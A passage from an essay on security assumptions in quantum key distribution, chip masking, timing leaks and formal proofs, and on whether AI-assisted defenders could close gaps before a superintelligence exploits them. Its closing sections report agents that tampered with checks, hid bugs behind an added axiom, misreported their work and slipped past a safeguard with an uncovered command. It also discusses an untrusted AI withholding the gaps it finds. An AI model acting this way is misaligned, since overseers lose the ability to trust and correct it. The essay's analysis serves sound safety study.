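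The other experiments have similar conditions. In the trapped-ion experiment, Alice and Bob's stations shared a laser system. Real users in different cities couldn't do this without opening another route between their laboratories. In the 25-kilometre experiment, a beam splitter chose Bob's measurement, so Meiers and colleagues have to assume that Eve could not influence its choice. They also rely on a narrow filter to stop her from reaching the ion with light sent through the fibre.

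*Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution using single-photon entanglement* (2024) states that its protocol relies on assumptions that "can never be proven to be true". If any one of them fails, the protocol is no longer secure.

### Boxes with a memory

Before anybody had built the boxes, *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Barrett, Colbeck and Kent, 2012) described a problem with using them more than once. A malicious manufacturer could make boxes that store everything they produce. On the first day the boxes work properly, and Alice and Bob get a secure key. On later days Alice and Bob have to announce some of the boxes' answers in public to check the score, and a box can replace a few of those answers with bits of the old key. If it does so rarely enough, the replacements look like ordinary noise.

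Encrypting the announced answers doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a box can also be programmed to leak information by making the protocol abort on a particular day. This leak is small, since the date of a single failure in a year of daily use reveals at most log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

The assumption that failed was that a protocol secure on its own remains secure when people repeat it with the same devices. Barrett and colleagues examined several remedies:

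- **Destroying or isolating each box after use.** This works in principle but is expensive, and even disposal is risky, since a box could change its chemical composition to record a secret bit.
- **Encrypting the test results.** This stops boxes from hiding old key bits in announcements, but not from leaking through failures.
- **Using several isolated boxes on each side.** Alice and Bob combine the boxes' outputs and shorten the key so that it survives the exposure of any one box. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that this is secure if the same two people always use the boxes with each other.

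None of the remedies that let Alice reuse her boxes protects her if she also exchanges keys with strangers. A shop might use its box with one customer on Monday and with Eve, posing as another customer, on Tuesday. Eve can then legitimately read Tuesday's test results, and the box can put Monday's secrets in them. Barrett and colleagues saw no complete defence, and *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) still called it an open question whether one exists. A review, *The future of secure communications* (2025), reports that extra measuring devices do not prevent this attack.

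*Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) notes that the scheme with Charlie avoids the problem on the measuring side because Charlie's detectors never handle the key. Device-independent QKD requires less trust in its devices, but they sit inside the laboratory and produce the secret. The newer design therefore replaces one assumption with another, that nobody reuses a device carelessly.

### Putting leaks into the model

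Designers of ordinary chips have faced the same choice between describing a leak and making it harmless. After Kocher's timing attacks and his later work on power consumption, theorists tried to include physical leakage in their proofs. In *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed general axioms for such leakage. The most influential was that only computation leaks information, which would mean that data sitting unused in memory is safe.

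Four years later, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds or longer after losing power, which let them recover encryption keys that no program was using. Theorists responded with models in which the whole memory may leak, as long as the total leakage stays below a limit. The proofs were again sound, but someone had to establish the limit for each real device.

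Masking is a more practical method. A chip splits each secret bit y into random shares, such as y₁ and y₂, where y = y₁ ⊕ y₂, and computes on the shares separately. Either share alone is a random bit. In *Private Circuits* (2003), Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner showed how to build a circuit in which an attacker who reads any t wires learns nothing secret. Real attackers measure the whole chip's power use, which mixes the signals from all the shares with noise. With enough noise, the number of measurements they need grows roughly as σ²ᵈ, where σ² is the strength of the noise relative to the signal and d is the number of shares. If σ² is 10, going from one share to three means the attacker needs about a hundred times as many measurements.

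These proofs gave each wire one value per step. In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different times, and a wire may flip several times before it settles. Such flips are called glitches. Suppose a wire should carry

r ⊕ x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂,

where r is a fresh random bit that hides the rest. If r arrives late and the wire treats it as 0 in the meantime, the wire briefly carries x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂, which equals x₁y. This is always 0 when y is 0, but is 1 half the time when y is 1. The chip's power use therefore depends on the secret, even though the final value on the wire doesn't.

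In 2005 Stefan Mangard and colleagues used this effect to recover keys from masked chips. A year later, Svetla Nikova, Christian Rechberger and Vincent Rijmen proposed circuits in which no part receives all the shares of a secret, so no glitch can combine them. This design rule repaired the gap without requiring anyone to predict when each signal arrives.

The rule still assumed that separate parts of a chip don't affect each other. In 2017 Thomas De Cnudde and colleagues placed the circuits for different shares close together and measured additional leakage, an effect of proximity similar to Rowhammer. By 2018 Sebastian Faust and colleagues had extended the attack model to cover glitches, interactions between neighbouring wires, and traces of a wire's previous value. Each extension made the model more realistic and added a physical property for engineers to check on the finished chip.

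### Constant time, variable clock

In constant-time code, the repair for Lucky Thirteen, secrets affect neither the order of instructions nor the memory addresses used, so the number of clock cycles should always be the same. An attacker across a network measures seconds, though, and

time = cycles / clock frequency.

Modern processors change their frequency to stay within power and heat limits, and the power they use depends slightly on the data. In *Hertzbleed* (2022), Yingchen Wang and colleagues showed that a secret can therefore change the running time of constant-time code. A 0.1 per cent drop in frequency makes a one-second calculation take about a millisecond longer. Wang's team remotely recovered complete keys from two implementations of the encryption method SIKE, in 36 hours and 89 hours.

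The cycle counts were right, but people had wrongly assumed that a cycle lasts equally long for every secret. The error went unnoticed partly because they thought only an attacker with physical access could measure power use. Running processors at a constant frequency largely removes the leak but makes them slower. Less than two months after the leak became public, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical attack that broke SIKE itself on an ordinary computer.

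### Enclosures, and attackers left out on purpose

The devices Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, which erase their keys when they detect tampering, already exist. One was IBM's 4758, a secure processor made for banks in the 1990s and enclosed in fine conducting mesh. There is no well-known report of anyone defeating that enclosure. But in 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from a 4758 without breaching it. They gave its banking software a sequence of permitted commands, exploiting an error in the specification of what the device should do on request.

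Cheaper enclosures have failed to stop physical attacks. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two certified card-payment terminals. The tamper sensors protected the processor and its keys, but an attacker could reach the connection that carried account details and PINs between the terminal and the customer's card. The designers had assumed that all the secrets were in the protected part.

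The most recent failures concern confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the company running the data centre can't read it. In the autumn of 2025, three groups of researchers published attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that each used a device placed on the connection between processor and memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the other two. Between them, the attacks affected server processors from Intel and AMD, and some recovered the keys used to prove to customers that a processor is genuine.

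The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer could recognise repeated values. The processor also didn't reliably check that memory returned the latest version of the data. Intel's earlier design for personal computers included such a check but protected only a small area of memory. Intel dropped the check on servers to protect hundreds of gigabytes.

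Intel and AMD replied, correctly, that their adversary models excluded attacks requiring physical access to the memory connection. The attacks also didn't depend on any previously unknown effect. But the owner of a data centre can have that access, and some customers want protection from the owner. For them, the exclusion was an error in the specification, although the documentation had disclosed it.

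### Are the assumptions converging?

The successful attacks in this record exploited weaknesses in detectors, clocks, wires, memory chips and the commands that devices accept. No attack violated quantum mechanics or sent a signal faster than light.

After an attack, designers can shorten the list of other assumptions by changing the design so that security no longer depends on how a component works. This removes a whole class of gaps, including those nobody has found, so nobody needs to look for new ways to blind Charlie's detectors. If designers instead add the newly found effect to their model, people tend to find another one, as happened with masking and with the monitors for blinded detectors.

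Device-independent QKD has taken this approach furthest, and its list of assumptions is short: quantum theory is right, the questions are random, the laboratories leak nothing, the ordinary computers can be trusted, the public channel is authentic, and nobody reuses the boxes unsafely. Most of these apply to any system that keeps secrets. But even a short list can be hard to check. For example, confirming that the laboratories leak nothing means ruling out every route out, as with the shielded computer. A superintelligence would look for gaps here, since it couldn't beat the limit on the game.

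Nobody has publicly broken a device-independent system through an overlooked assumption, but that is still weak evidence of security. The first device-independent key dates from 2022, only a few laboratories can make one, and there are no products to attack. People found the blinding attack after companies began selling detectors that others could take apart.

The approach is also hard to apply elsewhere. Alice and Bob can test sealed boxes only because entangled particles can reach a score that prearranged answers can't. No such test exists for an ordinary computer. Its maker could have stored a copy of every "random" key it will ever produce, and examining the keys wouldn't reveal this.

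## Could defenders with equally capable AI close the gaps first?

The argument's last step is that a superintelligence would find gaps and use them before anyone closed them. But defenders might have an equally capable AI, and they can start first. The outcome then depends on how many gaps the defenders can find and repair before the attack.

### The advantages of going first

Defenders can search a design for gaps before anyone uses it, when a repair means editing a file rather than recalling a product. They also have the source code and the chip's blueprints, which could reveal a flaw like Meltdown without an experiment, while an attacker may have only the finished device.

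Defenders can also remove what an attack relies on. In JavaScript, objects inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, so an attacker who alters a prototype affects every object that inherits from it. Researchers had used this to escape the sandbox where Firefox runs a website's code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that developers stopped fixing these escapes one by one and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. When Mythos Preview later searched Firefox for new escapes, it tried this route many times, but the change blocked these attempts.

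The most ambitious option is to extend a proof downward, so that it takes fewer layers on trust.

### A proof that reaches the processor

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report a machine-checked proof of its kernel, which they first published in September. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, most of them written by AI agents running on Claude, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted it. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rent of some computers.

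The main theorem concerns what a user sees on the screen. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This requires the kernel to start up correctly, keep programs out of its memory, and recover its files after a power failure. The proof covers the compiled kernel's bytes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers a disk that writes directly to memory, and start-up and assembly code of the kind that seL4's proof assumes is correct.

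While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program. One of the kernel bugs had gone unnoticed because xv6 was tested only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. On a processor that follows the RISC-V standard, the operating system must record which pages of memory are in use, unless it turns on a hardware feature that does this. QEMU does the recording even when the feature is off, so xv6 ran there without ever turning it on.

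Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found an error in the official RISC-V processor model, which is written in the Sail language. In the model, a processor core could write a page-table entry back to memory without checking whether the entry was still valid, so it could restore an entry that another core had just deleted. They discovered this when they could not finish their proof about page tables, and the model's developers agreed that the error was real. An agent later found a second error, in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean.

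The page-table error was found because the model allowed something that correct hardware never does, which made the proof fail. If a model instead omits something that real hardware does, as with Rowhammer, the proof can succeed and the gap remains.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for such omissions by writing 77 short test programs. They ran these on QEMU and, where the hardware allowed, on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, then checked whether the model could produce the same results. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk always handled requests in order, while QEMU's could reorder them.

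On the real board, the processor kept executing old instructions from its cache after a program had overwritten them in memory. xv6 did not clear this cache when it loaded a new program, so the processor could have run leftover instructions from an earlier one. The model published in September omitted this cache, so no proof based on it could have exposed the bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added the cache to the model and fixed xv6.

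Several assumptions remain. The meaning of the main theorem depends on about 26,000 lines of definitions, about 21,000 of which describe the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich know that the Sail model is too specific about how a processor stores recent address translations, but they haven't fixed this. The theorem doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. The model also assumes that memory returns only values that something wrote there, which excludes Rowhammer. The proof removes many places where software could fail, but it doesn't close the physical gaps beneath the processor's instructions.

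Defenders also have to update the proof when they fix the code. Any change to xv6 alters the compiled kernel and breaks parts of the proof. The agents usually took about 35 minutes to repair the proof, but the slowest repair took 12 hours.

### Solvers that have to justify their answers

Many verification tools rely on a program called a solver instead of checking a proof themselves. They turn the claim into a logical formula and use the solver to determine whether a counterexample exists. If the solver wrongly reports that there is none, the tool accepts a false theorem.

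*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* takes the solver out of the trusted computing base by making it produce a certificate, a list of steps that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a formula requires all four of these statements to hold:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The certificate first shows that x must be true, because if x were false, the first statement would require y to be true and the second would require y to be false. It then shows that x can't be true either, because the last two statements would conflict in the same way. The checker only has to confirm each step, without searching for anything.

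AI agents usually built two separate checkers for each kind of certificate. The checkers approved all 3,726 answers that a solver gave during the verification of 20 software packages, including those that contain the main checkers. The work also exposed errors that could make five solvers and three older proof checkers accept false claims. Tobias Philipp, who led the project at the German company secunet, reported most of these errors on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the developers of two solvers, clasp and z3, had fixed four of the five errors reported to them. Another developer had not replied, and someone had already reported an error in that developer's software and proposed a fix.

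The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their work was sound. One component passed its tests every time, yet four of six independent reviews found serious faults in it. One reviewer built a file that made the system certify a false proof.

Philipp warns that these reviews were less independent than they sound. Almost all the agents used the same Claude model, and the rest used other models from the same family. Running them separately stops one from copying another's answer, but they may still make the same mistakes. This matters less for proofs, because different proof tools check them. Specifications and reviews have no such check, and Philipp suggests using a second family of models.

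### Do the flaws run out?

If the number of flaws is limited, a defender who keeps searching should eventually find most of them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that Firefox has a finite number of bugs and that AI is making it possible to find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the developer has a fix.) Attackers used to benefit from flaws that machines missed but a skilled person could find after months of work. If machines can find those flaws cheaply, attackers lose that advantage.

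Firefox's developers fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, according to figures Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart. They fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and people outside Mozilla reported 41.

These figures do not show that the bugs are running out. The chart ends at its highest point, and Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all the bugs. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes. The later search used better methods as well as a stronger model, but the increase suggests that one searcher's poor result is weak evidence of what a better one would find. To show that bugs were running out, someone would have to search unchanged code repeatedly with strong and varied systems and find fewer each time.

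Mozilla makes a better case that a more capable AI would not find entirely new kinds of bugs. Its engineers had seen no bugs that an elite researcher couldn't have found, and they argue that programmers design software like Firefox in separate parts so that people can understand it. They admit that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand. The argument is also much weaker for hardware, because parts that are separate in a design can still affect each other physically, as memory cells do in Rowhammer attacks.

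The largest repair effort of 2026 suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects, where it reported 23,019 possible flaws. People then had to confirm, report and fix each one. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

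By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Many of the reports were recent, so more repairs were likely to follow. But progress was still slow after almost five months (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic had reached 26,153 findings, but it showed only 202 repairs in its detailed list and claimed 421 on its dashboard, less than 2 per cent of the total either way. At least 18 flaws had been repaired before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same ones.

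Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has an interest in making its model look effective. Some of the findings were also false alarms. Still, both accounts describe a large backlog. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can repair flaws and deliver the updates quickly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

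Organisations that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic reports that customers used another Claude model to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The builder of a single proven device would also be repairing its own code, and would have far less of it than the open-source projects combined.

### One open gap can be enough

The attacker may need only one gap, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a device has *n* gaps, any one of which is enough for an attack. The defender closes each with probability *d* before the attack, and the attacker finds each with probability *a*. If all these events are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one open gap is

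1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ.

| Gaps | Defender closes | Attacker finds | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% | 17% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 9% |

In the first row, the defender is better at finding gaps than the attacker and still probably loses. With 20 gaps, the defender would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent to bring the attacker's chance down to 5 per cent. Designing the device to have only two gaps helps more than raising the defender's success rate from 95 to 99 per cent.

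The defender also has to repair the gaps it finds. If it finds 95 per cent of the 20 gaps but repairs only 90 per cent of those in time, the attacker's chance of success rises from 60 to 94 per cent.

Layers of defence, by contrast, lower an attacker's chance of success. A single Firefox bug is usually not enough to take over a computer, because the attacker also has to escape the sandbox. If an attacker had to get through two independent layers, each like the one in the table's first row, the chance of success would fall from 60 to 36 per cent.

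### Shared blind spots

Real searches are not independent, since some gaps are harder to find than others and similar AIs tend to miss the same ones, which is why Philipp's warning about using one model family matters. Suppose the defender searches the 20-gap device twice, and each search finds 95 per cent of the gaps. Independent searches would together miss only one gap in 400, and the attacker's chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If the second search misses the same gaps as the first, the chance stays at 60 per cent.

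A defender's blind spot does much less harm if the attacker shares it, because an attacker who can find only gaps that the defender has closed will fail. But a defender can't rely on this, because a different attacker might not have the same blind spot. In the table's first case, an attacker who could find every gap the defender missed would succeed 64 per cent of the time.

One blind spot may also hide many gaps. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender doesn't know about some physical effect and so misses all 20 gaps. Otherwise, the defender finds every one. The defender still finds 95 per cent on average, but the attacker's chance of success is now only about 5 per cent. If the attack succeeds, though, all 20 gaps are open, so closing the one the attacker used won't stop the next attack. Layers of defence that depend on the same effect would also fail together.

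### Hardware already in use

The table assumes that the defender can close a gap after finding it. A software update can do this in hours, but it can't change hardware, such as the spacing between memory cells in a chip. Sometimes software can work around a hardware flaw, as KAISER did for Meltdown. Otherwise the owner has to replace the chip, and until then the attacker can exploit a known gap. The updatable designs that Omohundro recommends help only with the parts that an update can change.

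Better AI could help design replacement hardware faster, but factories still have to make it and owners have to install it. A defender with a superintelligence could therefore know about a hardware gap for months or years without being able to close it. Designers of a new device have a better chance, because they can test prototypes and change the hardware before relying on it.

### When the defender's AI can't be trusted

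Defenders may not have an equally capable AI that they can trust. If they want a device proven secure to confine the first superintelligence, any other AI they have will be weaker. They could ask the superintelligence to look for gaps in the device, but it might have reasons not to report some of them.

Present systems are already unreliable helpers, even without any such motive. During the xv6 project, an agent that could not complete a proof changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug it had not noticed. Another proof was meant to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded this problem in a long document, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

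In Philipp's project, one agent had instructions to deceive the system's checks. It altered the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. When a safeguard blocked another agent during a legitimate clean-up, the agent tried a command that the safeguard did not cover.

Defenders can still use an untrusted AI for some tasks. They can test any gap it reports and run any proof it offers through a trustworthy checker. But they can't verify a claim that no gaps remain, because no certificate can show that a model omits nothing important.

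Defenders could plant some flaws and see whether their AI reports them. Philipp's team tested its own safeguards in a similar way and found six weaknesses, but such a test covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. An AI that could recognise the planted flaws might report only those. Asking several AIs from different developers would make it harder to hide a gap, but only if at least one of them could find the gap and was willing to report it.
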